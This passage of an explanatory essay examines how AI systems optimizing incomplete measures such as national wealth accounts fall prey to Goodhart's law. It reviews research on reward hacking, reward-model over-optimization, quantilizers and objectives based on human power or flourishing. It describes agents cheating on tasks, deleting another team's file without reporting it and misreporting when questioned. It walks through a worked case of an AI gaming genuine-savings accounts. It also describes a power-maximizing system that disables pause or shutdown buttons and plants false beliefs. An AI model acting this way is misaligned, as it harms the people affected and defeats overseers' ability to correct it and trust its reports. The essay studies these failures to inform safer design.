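Their first theorem is that if a robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that counts, so it would not have settled yet.

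The owner doesn't necessarily lose from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a company's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The company values the sum of all four, but their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system begins with low revenue and engagement, and the company rewards it only for those two.

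| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting level, while the score rises throughout. If the company had tested the system only up to the midway point, it would have had good reason to continue.

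The second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete score eventually lowers the owner's well-being without limit, whichever algorithm the robot uses, if two conditions hold. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition usually holds when each further increase in any attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

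The theorem does not apply if schools can replace wetlands at a constant rate without limit, as the most optimistic version of weak sustainability assumes. Whether it applies to a wealth account therefore depends on how far other assets can replace natural ones, which is disputed. It probably applies to a stable climate or breathable air, but may not apply to timber.

A physical limit can prevent the worst result by raising the lowest value that an omitted asset can reach. Suppose operators forbid an AI system to let an aquifer fall below half full. If the system gains from pumping, it will probably drain the aquifer to half full and keep it there, so the operators should choose a level that people could live with permanently. But they can only set limits for assets they have thought of.

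### Why few measures are safe to optimize fully

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms.

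Their rough rule is that a proxy can omit details if all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes. No wealth account comes close to meeting this standard. The things the accounts omit, including courts, trust, groundwater and protection from catastrophe, would together have to matter less than the smallest entry, such as a country's tin deposits.

The requirement becomes much stricter if the robot can choose at random between plans. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which plan is best and which is worst, but differ on a middling plan. That plan is as good as a 60% chance of the best plan and a 40% chance of the worst under the true reward, but only as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst under the proxy. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst plans then scores higher than the middling plan on the proxy but lower on the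 true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in any environment with a finite number of states and actions, unless the two measures rank every plan identically or one of them rates all plans the same.

The theorem shows that a harmful choice exists, but not that an optimizer will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, even though doing so would count as a plan with a low score and a high true value.

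They also prove that for any finite list of plans, some imperfect but useful proxy is unhackable. This suggests a more modest role for genuine savings. An AI system could draw up ten investment plans, and a ministry could use genuine savings to help compare them, after checking by other means that none exploits a gap in the accounts. The ministry could check ten plans this way, but not every plan a system could devise.

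### Rare, very large errors

A measure can match its goal closely in ordinary cases and still fail at the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. The effect of keeping only the options with the highest scores then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

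If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never occur, so a plan needs real merit as well as luck to score highest. If errors have a heavy tail, a few are enormous, and the highest-scoring plans are mostly those with the largest errors. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top plans. The measure works very well, even among the highest-scoring plans, if the goal has the heavier tail.

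For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may do harm. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

At least one wealth account fails even the first of these standards. Growth rates in UNEP's and the World Bank's accounts explained only about 2% of each other's variation, which is a correlation of about 0.14. If both had a correlation of 0.9 with true wealth growth, they would have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. So at most one of them is that accurate, and nobody knows which one, if either.

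El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The designer's measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction score was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the designer's measure had a true satisfaction score of only 986. The simulation is very simple, so its numbers don't apply to real systems, but an AI managing an economy would also change the people and markets that its measure describes.

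Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) similarly conclude in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of the goal and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores gives ever better results. If errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the selected options end up no better than average. They tested two reward models (AI models trained to predict which answers people prefer), and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but scores are only indirect evidence about errors.

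For genuine savings, however, the evidence suggests that very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. Estimates from two databases differed by 0.92% of national income on average, but by more than 20% for Cyprus in one year. If all the differences followed one bell curve, a gap that large would be about 17 standard deviations from zero and should almost never happen. An optimizer that could choose where to search would seek out cases like Cyprus, where the error may be large.

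Both papers mostly assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options, maximizing the measure can make the expected outcome infinitely bad, even if the error averages zero for every option. Wealth accounts might have this pattern, because statisticians have the least experience pricing plans that would push an ecosystem or a government towards collapse.

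### Experiments with reward models

Developers often train a language model by scoring its answers with a reward model and adjusting the language model to score higher. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then adjusted language models to score higher on the smaller ones.

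At first, both the proxy score and the true score rose. Then the true score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and took its square root, *d*. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed this curve:

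true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* and *β* are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaks when the system picks the best of 20 answers, picking the best of about 9,700 would lose the entire gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers and then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. Quality also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, which changes the model step by step, though the formula was slightly different.

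Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall in the true score. Surprisingly, a language model five times larger didn't over-optimize more, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. But these models only wrote text and couldn't pump an aquifer or rewrite an accounting rule. A more capable agent might also find errors in the measure that a less capable one would miss.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A curve from the 2022 experiments fitted those results too. So the problem doesn't come from having a separate reward model.

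Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They assume that the true quality of the options follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If people have made *M* comparisons between pairs of options, and the system may move a divergence of *K* from its original behaviour, then:

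greatest possible gain = *σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

Here *p* is the share of options relevant to the task. If all options are relevant (*p* = 1), 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as many comparisons raises the limit by only 38%. Beyond that limit, further optimization can't produce real improvement and may do harm. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

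Evidence about the long run is much scarcer than evidence about which of two answers people prefer. The best-studied tests of genuine savings cover only six separate 50-year periods. If a similar law holds for economic plans, so few periods would justify very little optimization.

### How often today's agents cheat

Besides writing answers that score well with a reward model, AI agents can tamper with the test itself. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

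Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The deletion increased free space, but that measure didn't account for the other team's loss.

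The low rates are real progress. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of programming tasks early in the year. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't show exactly how much agents have improved. The InternetUA article also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

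If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. A national wealth account has many more than 100 entries, so it could give an agent even more opportunities to cheat.

Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time when testers asked them about it afterwards, so operators can't rely on an agent's own report.

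### The example country, gamed

The example country has a national income of $100 billion and genuine savings of $3 billion. Assume the savings figure is correct and the government now rewards an AI system for raising it. The system takes three steps.

First, it relabels $3 billion of ordinary consumption, such as sports events and catering, as education. Next, it lowers the carbon price from $51 to $1 a ton, which cuts recorded pollution damage from $2 billion to $1 billion. It could defend the new price by counting only damage inside the country's borders. Finally, it pumps water from an aquifer that the accounts leave out, sells the extra crops for $5 billion and invests the money. The water would have been worth $10 billion to later generations.

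| Step | Change in the formula | Published genuine savings | True change in wealth | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $3 billion | $3 billion | none |
| Relabel consumption | education rises from 4 to 7 | $6 billion | $3 billion | adversarial, by changing the measure directly |
| Lower the carbon price | pollution falls from 2 to 1 | $7 billion | $3 billion | adversarial, by changing the measure directly |
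| Drain the aquifer | gross saving rises from 22 to 27 | $12 billion | −$2 billion | adversarial and extremal |

All three steps are what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, in which a reward leads someone to exploit the measure. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the government had relabelled the spending itself, without an AI system responding to a reward, the failure would be causal. If the system had simply picked the lowest of several good-faith estimates of the carbon price, the failure would be mainly regressional. But using $44 a ton, the bottom of one published range, would have added only $0.14 billion.

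Leaving the aquifer out of the measure is also an extremal failure. The omission did little harm while farmers pumped only a little water, but it became serious when an optimizer had a reason to pump much more.

An auditor could find the relabelled spending and the new carbon price by comparing this year's rules with last year's. Both could be reversed without loss, since neither changed the economy. The drained aquifer is much harder to detect and correct, because every entry in the accounts is accurate, the system broke no rule, and the water is gone. A test for cheating might find nothing wrong, so a model with a cheating rate of zero could still drain the aquifer. An alarm set at zero, or even at 5% of national income, would not go off while the country became poorer.

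### Correcting the measure as errors appear

The owner could add the aquifer to the accounts and continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this by letting the owner change the robot's score at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the owner's safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy a lot of something valuable for almost no gain.

They get a better result by assuming that the robot never wastes resources. At each interval, the owner should reward it for increasing the attributes that would currently benefit people most per unit of resources. A higher score then means a better world, but only for small changes from the current state. The owner has to update the score before the robot moves too far, which requires knowing the state of everything that matters, including whatever the score omits. The robot also mustn't interfere with the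 updates.

A government that relied on published wealth accounts would update the score too late, because a large team of agents could drain several aquifers before the accounts showed the depletion of the first. The government would have to collect data much faster or make the agents work much more slowly, which would reduce the benefit of using them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair a faulty score and proves, under its assumptions, that optimizing the repaired score does at least as well as a chosen reference policy. If the reference is a competent ministry's usual planning, that guarantee would rule out the kind of loss in the example. But the feedback helps only if people judge plans correctly, and their errors about the distant future may go undetected for decades.

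Correction works best for losses that people can notice and reverse. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that the nature of metrics makes some distortion unavoidable. Once the accounts include an aquifer, for example, the system has a reason to look for another asset that they omit.

### Staying close to normal behaviour

Operators could instead penalize unusual behaviour. Developers already do this with language models, using a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports using ordinary behaviour as the reference, because designers usually pick a proxy for how well it tracks the true goal under that behaviour. Reward hacking can then be defined as optimizing the proxy and doing worse on the true goal than ordinary behaviour would.

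Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one plan in a trillion contains an accounting error worth a million points. A system that chose such a plan once in every 100,000 decisions, and behaved normally the rest of the time, would raise its average score by 10 points. Its KL divergence would be about 0.00015. Choosing the better of two random plans has a divergence of 0.19, over a thousand times more. The penalty would therefore be tiny, even though the system's whole advantage came from errors.

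Capping the score of any single plan prevents this. With a cap of 20 points, the same trick would add only 0.0002 points on average. But the system then has no reason to prefer an excellent plan to one that just reaches the cap.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the true score for a given amount of divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

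A penalty on unusual behaviour also assumes that usual behaviour is acceptable. If ministries have been depleting aquifers for decades, a system that copies the ministries will keep depleting them without penalty, and a plan to stop might count as a large departure. Operators could penalize changes in the world instead of changes in behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly constant, gains in a suitably chosen score are real gains. But the robot would have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, which they concede is difficult.

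### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

The last approach is to limit how hard the system searches. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list as a possible alternative to maximizing a reward. It starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human planners might produce, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the best-scoring 1%.

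This gives a simple guarantee:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary plan

The guarantee holds because picking from the top 1% makes any one plan at most 100 times as likely as before. It covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure, however large the errors in the score are.

Suppose one in every 1,000 plans that ministries produce would drain the aquifer, and those plans have the highest scores. A system that maximized the score would choose one of them every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% would choose one 10% of the time, and a quantilizer with *q* = 10% would choose one 1% of the time.

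Greater caution gives up some of the gain. If scores follow a bell curve, plans in the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, those in the top 10% about 1.8, and those in the top half 0.8. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the true goal would be used only to narrow the choice to roughly the top half of plans, which gives up most of the possible benefit. A company or government that accepted that loss would also have to compete with others that didn't.

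The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. If they carry a 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% could raise that chance to 10%. The quantilizer also can't choose a kind of plan that people have never considered, because the collection won't include it. This rules out both new ways of gaming the accounts and new ways of saving the aquifer.

Repeated use weakens the protection further, because small risks add up over many decisions. Operators could reduce this buildup of risk by applying the rule once to a complete long-term plan instead of to each decision. They would then need a large collection of such plans, with good reason to believe nearly all of them are safe, and no government has one.

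## Design studies: proposed objectives based on long-run welfare or human power

An optimizer still needs a measure for ranking its plans, even if it searches less hard. Several researchers have proposed measures meant to capture more of what people value than a wealth account does. Some proposals would rank policies by a welfare figure that voters define, while others would have an AI system increase people's free time, flourishing or power over their own lives. Most of these proposals exist only as equations or small simulations.

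### Voting on values and betting on policies

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000, final version 2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that separates the choice of a goal from the choice of how to reach it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. Speculators would bet on how proposed policies would affect the measure, and a policy would become law if the market clearly expected it to raise welfare. In *Futarchy*, a shorter statement of the idea, Hanson suggests that GDP may be good enough, but that representatives could improve on it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment.

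Suppose a government is considering a school reform. Traders buy and sell a "reform" asset and a "no reform" asset, both of which pay out shares in a stock index fund in proportion to measured welfare. If welfare turns out to be 0.127, each asset pays 0.127 shares. Once the government decides, it cancels all trades in the asset for the option it rejected. So if "reform" trades at 0.130 and "no reform" at 0.127, traders expect welfare to be about 2.4% higher with the reform.

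Hanson cites evidence that betting markets forecast well. They came closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that the comparison with polls is misleading because a poll measures current opinion and doesn't forecast the result. Hanson found no study that directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, the obvious alternative for a government that wants expert advice.

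In wealth accounts, whoever makes the forecast sets the prices. Futarchy would remove this weakness, because anyone who thought a market forecast was wrong could make money by correcting it. But if copies of one AI model did most of the trading, they might all make the same mistake, and few other traders would have enough money to correct it.

The official welfare figure would also be open to manipulation, because traders would back a policy that they expected to raise it, even if the policy did nothing for anyone's welfare. The design therefore bars markets from approving substantial changes to how officials measure welfare, and makes the measuring agencies independent. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* recommends including every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the available figures are noisy. This makes sense when traders can't affect the noise, since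 random errors tend to cancel out. An AI system that could influence the errors would have a reason to push them all in the same direction.

A harder problem arises when the decision-makers know more than the traders. Suppose welfare will be 0.130 in a good year and 0.120 in a bad one, and the government can tell which is coming and adopts the reform only before good years. Traders will then correctly price "reform" at 0.130 and "no reform" at 0.120, even if the reform has no effect. Letting the market decide would prevent this, as would having the informed officials trade. An AI adviser that knew much more than the traders would create the same distortion if it decided which policies went ahead.

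Some blockchain projects have taken up the idea, but no country has.

### A goal for the far future

Hanson has recently worried that the world's increasingly uniform culture is drifting towards a collapse of civilization. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, proposes giving about 30% of the weight in the welfare measure to a "sacred" long-term goal that a collapse would prevent, such as having a million people living in space by an early date. The rest would go to ordinary goals such as peace, income, respect and leisure. Hanson argues that people might accept sacrifices for a sacred goal that they would refuse to make for a mundane one.

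Voters may not want such a measure. *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?*, also on Overcoming Bias, reports 25 polls on the social network X, with unusually low response rates. Protecting freedoms ranked first among 32 priorities, while the space goal ranked 18th, just ahead of population and fertility. The median discount rate respondents chose was 2.1%, at which a loss a century from now counts about an eighth as much as the same loss today. Hanson concluded that futarchy could prevent a collapse only after a big shift in values.

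The polls also support the economist Tyler Cowen's doubt that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Seven of the 32 priorities looked more like means to other items on the list than outcomes in themselves. If voters put favoured policies into the welfare measure, they would be deciding in advance what the market was supposed to determine.

Betting works worst over long periods. Hanson acknowledges that risk and delay discourage speculators from correcting prices. Everyone who bet on the year 2150 would die before the bet was settled, and a trader who correctly predicted the end of civilization could not collect the winnings. The space goal is also easy to game. A government could meet it by sending a million people to live in cramped stations that depended on Earth for food. This would not make civilization any more likely to survive.

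### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, a simulation that Stephan Zheng and co-authors published in 2022, was an early attempt to have an AI system optimize a stated social objective. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A separate AI planner set income tax rates, and both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error.

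One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. If total income is 100 and equality is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 50. A tax that lowers total income to 90 but raises equality to 0.6 increases the score to 54. A 2020 version reportedly scored 16% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner's taxes did well even though the workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

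The simulation shows that a planner can adapt to people who game its rules. It didn't test what happens when the planner games its own objective, because the program calculated equality and productivity exactly and the planner couldn't change the calculation. The objective also covered only income in a small simulated world with no later generations.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose having AI systems increase people's power, which they define as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system needs a list of things people might want, a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave. It doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants, since people's goals change and are hard to infer.

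For each goal on the list, the system estimates the probability *p* that a person who pursued it would achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is:

power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has at best a 50% chance of getting any particular outcome. The squared probabilities add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as having no choice.

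Earlier researchers measured "empowerment" by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. A system that maximized their measure would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham allow for human error, so their system would eventually stop adding options. In their formula, if a person is 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular wrong one, the best number of options is about 19. But with 19 options the person gets the intended result only about 53% of the time, compared with 83% with five. Many people would prefer five. Raising the exponent in the formula above 2 would favour fewer options, but someone has to choose the exponent.

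The system also assumes that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to acting otherwise. This gives it a reason to make promises, for example by labelling its buttons and committing to do what the labels say. People can plan better when they know how a machine will respond, so their measured power goes up.

### Sharing power between people

Adding up everyone's bits would let the system take power from many people and give it to a few. Heitzig and Potham instead work with *X*, the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach. At each moment, the system tries to keep this total low:

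1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + 1/*X*₃ + …

Going from two options to one raises a person's term from 0.5 to 1, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005. If two people have two options each, the total is 1. Leaving one of them with a single option would raise the total above 1, even if the other gained a million options. Heitzig and Potham connect this to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

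The protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people who have two options each, the total is 1.5. If the system removes one person's last choice, leaving a single option, and gives the others five options each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that if each term is 1/*X*^*ξ*, a person's last choice can be outweighed only by gains to more than 2^*ξ* − 1 other people who start with two options each. Protecting it against gains to eight billion others would require a *ξ* of about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people.

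Births are also a problem for the measure. Every extra person adds a positive term to the total, so a system that could affect population size would have a reason to keep the population small. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people and expect population ethics problems in very large settings.

The system adds up its scores for all future moments, discounting later ones. The 2025 version also applies an exponent of 1.1 to each moment's total before adding it to the sum. This penalizes uneven power over time, so one very bad period counts for more than several slightly bad ones.

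### Soft maximization and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some important aspects of power, so the system doesn't always choose the action with the best score. Long-run scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. In their experiment, the probability of choosing an action was proportional to the absolute value of its score, raised to the power of −5. With two actions that score −1 and −1.1, the system picks the better one about 62% of the time, and with scores of −1 and −2, about 97% of the time.

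This softness helps with small errors in the metric but not with large ones. If an error gives a harmful plan a score of −0.1 while an ordinary plan scores −1, the system is 100,000 times as likely to choose the harmful plan. A quantilizer, by contrast, limits how much more likely any plan becomes, however high its score.

The experiment used a small grid with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door and wanted to reach a particular square. The robot didn't know which square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door let the person reach more squares, so the robot helped with the person's goal without having to work out which square it was.

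This is a good result on an easy test. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power among several people. The robot also had no way to deceive anyone or alter the metric, and unlocking a door is an unusually clear case of giving someone more options.

### Pause buttons and false beliefs

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham start from a list of properties that a measure of power should have, such as counting a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. They prove which formulas satisfy the list and work out how a system using those formulas would behave in simple situations. The paper reports no new experiments.

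Much of the expected behaviour is welcome. The system would usually divide resources equally and follow social norms that help people reach their goals. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. For example, if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and isn't in much of a hurry, the system would ask once and then obey.

But the system would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but might disable the button if it predicted that people were likely to press it, or if they would lose a lot of power while the system was off. The system would be most likely to disable the pause button of people who depend on it heavily, and those people may have the strongest reason to keep control of it.

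The system might also give people false beliefs about each other. During a drought, for example, each household might save water only if it thought its neighbours were saving too. If most were not, the system could increase everyone's options by telling each household that the others were saving. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating such false beliefs. They also note that the system might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

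Heitzig and Potham write that it's unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power. That defence depends on the metric being right, but both expect it to leave something out. A person who wants to pause the system may have noticed what is missing.

They also warn that the system's models of the world and of human behaviour could drift towards "wishful thinking". If its models assumed that people rarely made mistakes, the system would rate their power higher without having done anything to increase it. They call for independent attempts to break the approach, and for tests with real people, before anyone relies on it.

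### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a measure that regulators could use to limit automation. It multiplies three components:

Human Utility Factor = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

Agency depends on employment, on whether wages reach a living-wage floor, and on how much of the time freed by automation people can use for family and rest. Wellbeing depends on family time and rest. Economic stability combines income per person, equality and employment. The measure multiplies its components, so a zero in any one makes the whole measure zero. A society where nobody had a job would score zero, even if everyone had a generous income from other sources.

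Kandasamy tested the measure in a simulated economy with three agents representing government, industry and the population. In one version, the agents followed rules derived from the formula and ended up close to the formula's recommended level of automation. This is weak evidence, since aiming for that level was one of the rules. In another version, the agents learned by trial and error, with the Human Utility Factor as their only reward. Under settings based on the United States, they automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. The score rose as people gained a lot of free time and their wages fell below the living-wage floor.

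Kandasamy concludes that regulators need to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. But the formula's recommendation has a similar problem. The table compares the learned result with the formula's best plan, which automates 20 hours a week under settings based on Canada. The component values for that plan come from the paper's equations and parameters, with the redistributed time split equally between family and rest.

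| | Formula's best plan, Canadian settings | Learning agents, US settings |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Wellbeing | 1.94 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Economic stability | 0.98 | about 1.0 |
| Human Utility Factor | 1.37 | 1.4 to 1.7 |

The formula allows extra free time to make up for low pay, so even in its best plan, wages fall to 72% of their starting level, below the floor of 85%. The learning agents used this trade-off more aggressively, which did not require finding an obscure loophole.

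The minimum level of redistribution is uncertain too. With the paper's listed parameters for the United States, people would need to keep about 24% of the freed time for family and rest for any automation to be beneficial. The threshold is 42% in the paper's charts, which use parameter values from the simulation, where industry chose how much of the gains went to owners and government set how strongly automation affected inequality. The threshold offers little protection if the agents it restricts can change the values that determine it.

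The measure also describes current conditions and omits natural capital and the risk of catastrophe, so a society could raise its score while using up what later generations will need.

### Flourishing as an objective

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would judge AI systems by six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine surveys with other data, such as healthcare records and air quality, and add up the six scores with weights that society chooses. Their "return on flourishing" is the change in this total divided by the cost of achieving it. They also propose a reward for AI systems:

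reward = *α* × profit or output + *β* × flourishing

As AI made goods more abundant, *β* would approach 1 and flourishing would become the dominant goal.

As in a wealth account, a gain in one area can hide a loss in another. With equal weights, a 12-point rise in emotional well-being and a 6-point fall in planetary well-being give a net gain of one point. Ruan and colleagues therefore call for separate safeguards against unacceptable losses. Dividing by cost causes a different problem, because a $1 million project that adds one point scores higher than a $200 million project that adds 100. An optimizer that maximized this ratio could leave undone most of the good it was able to do.

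An AI system could also change how people answer the surveys. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others (2026), who assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People given the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. A system rewarded for people's emotional well-being might use flattery to keep them happy while their friendships declined.

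The framework has had no field trial, and its weights are not based on data. Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready to serve as a reward for an AI system acting on its own. Hilliard and others scored 28 AI models on seven aspects of flourishing in a related benchmark, but they rated what the models write, not the effects on users.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) gives the theory behind the framework. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable intellectual work) will make prices and wages poor guides to what benefits people. For example, a discovery that costs nothing to copy might transform lives, and a profitable product might create the desire it satisfies. Ruan therefore defines value as the lasting difference something makes to people's ability to flourish, within social and planetary limits. Ruan also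 requires that people be able to refuse, leave and change their minds.

Ruan leaves out equations, arguing that society should first decide whose flourishing counts, which losses are unacceptable and who gets to choose. This order is sensible, but it means the theory can't yet rank two plans unless one is better in every respect. The theory could help people decide which limits to place on an AI system, though nobody has tested whether different people applying it would reach the same decisions.

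### Whose goals the system serves

All these objectives depend on someone's choices, such as the weights in a flourishing score or the list of goals in a measure of power. Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. A company's system can be directly aligned while it pollutes a river or manipulates voters.

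Social alignment depends on which society the designers have in mind. Korinek and Balwit point out that a system can serve a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers at the expense of everyone outside it. Futarchy has the same problem at the national level. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests in a footnote that a country might give people anywhere in the world a weight of 10%, and allies and possible future children 50%. At those weights, a policy that gained citizens $1 billion would pass even if it cost distant foreigners $9 billion.

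Including more people makes agreement harder, because large groups share fewer preferences than small ones. Korinek and Balwit also warn against relying on an altruistic operator to resolve the disagreement. If the operator misjudges what people want, or if people change their minds, the operator becomes a dictator unless some democratic process can correct the mistake. The same problem arises with an AI system that pursues a fixed measure of human power and resists attempts to change that measure.

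### Power compared with wealth

An AI system that maximized human power would avoid some of the harm that one maximizing wealth could do. A dam that impoverishes 900 villagers and enriches 100 landowners can raise total wealth, but the power metric would give much more weight to the villagers' lost options. It could also count the loss of a vote or of the freedom to move, which a wealth account would record only through effects on other assets.

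| | Inclusive wealth | Human power |
|---|---|---|
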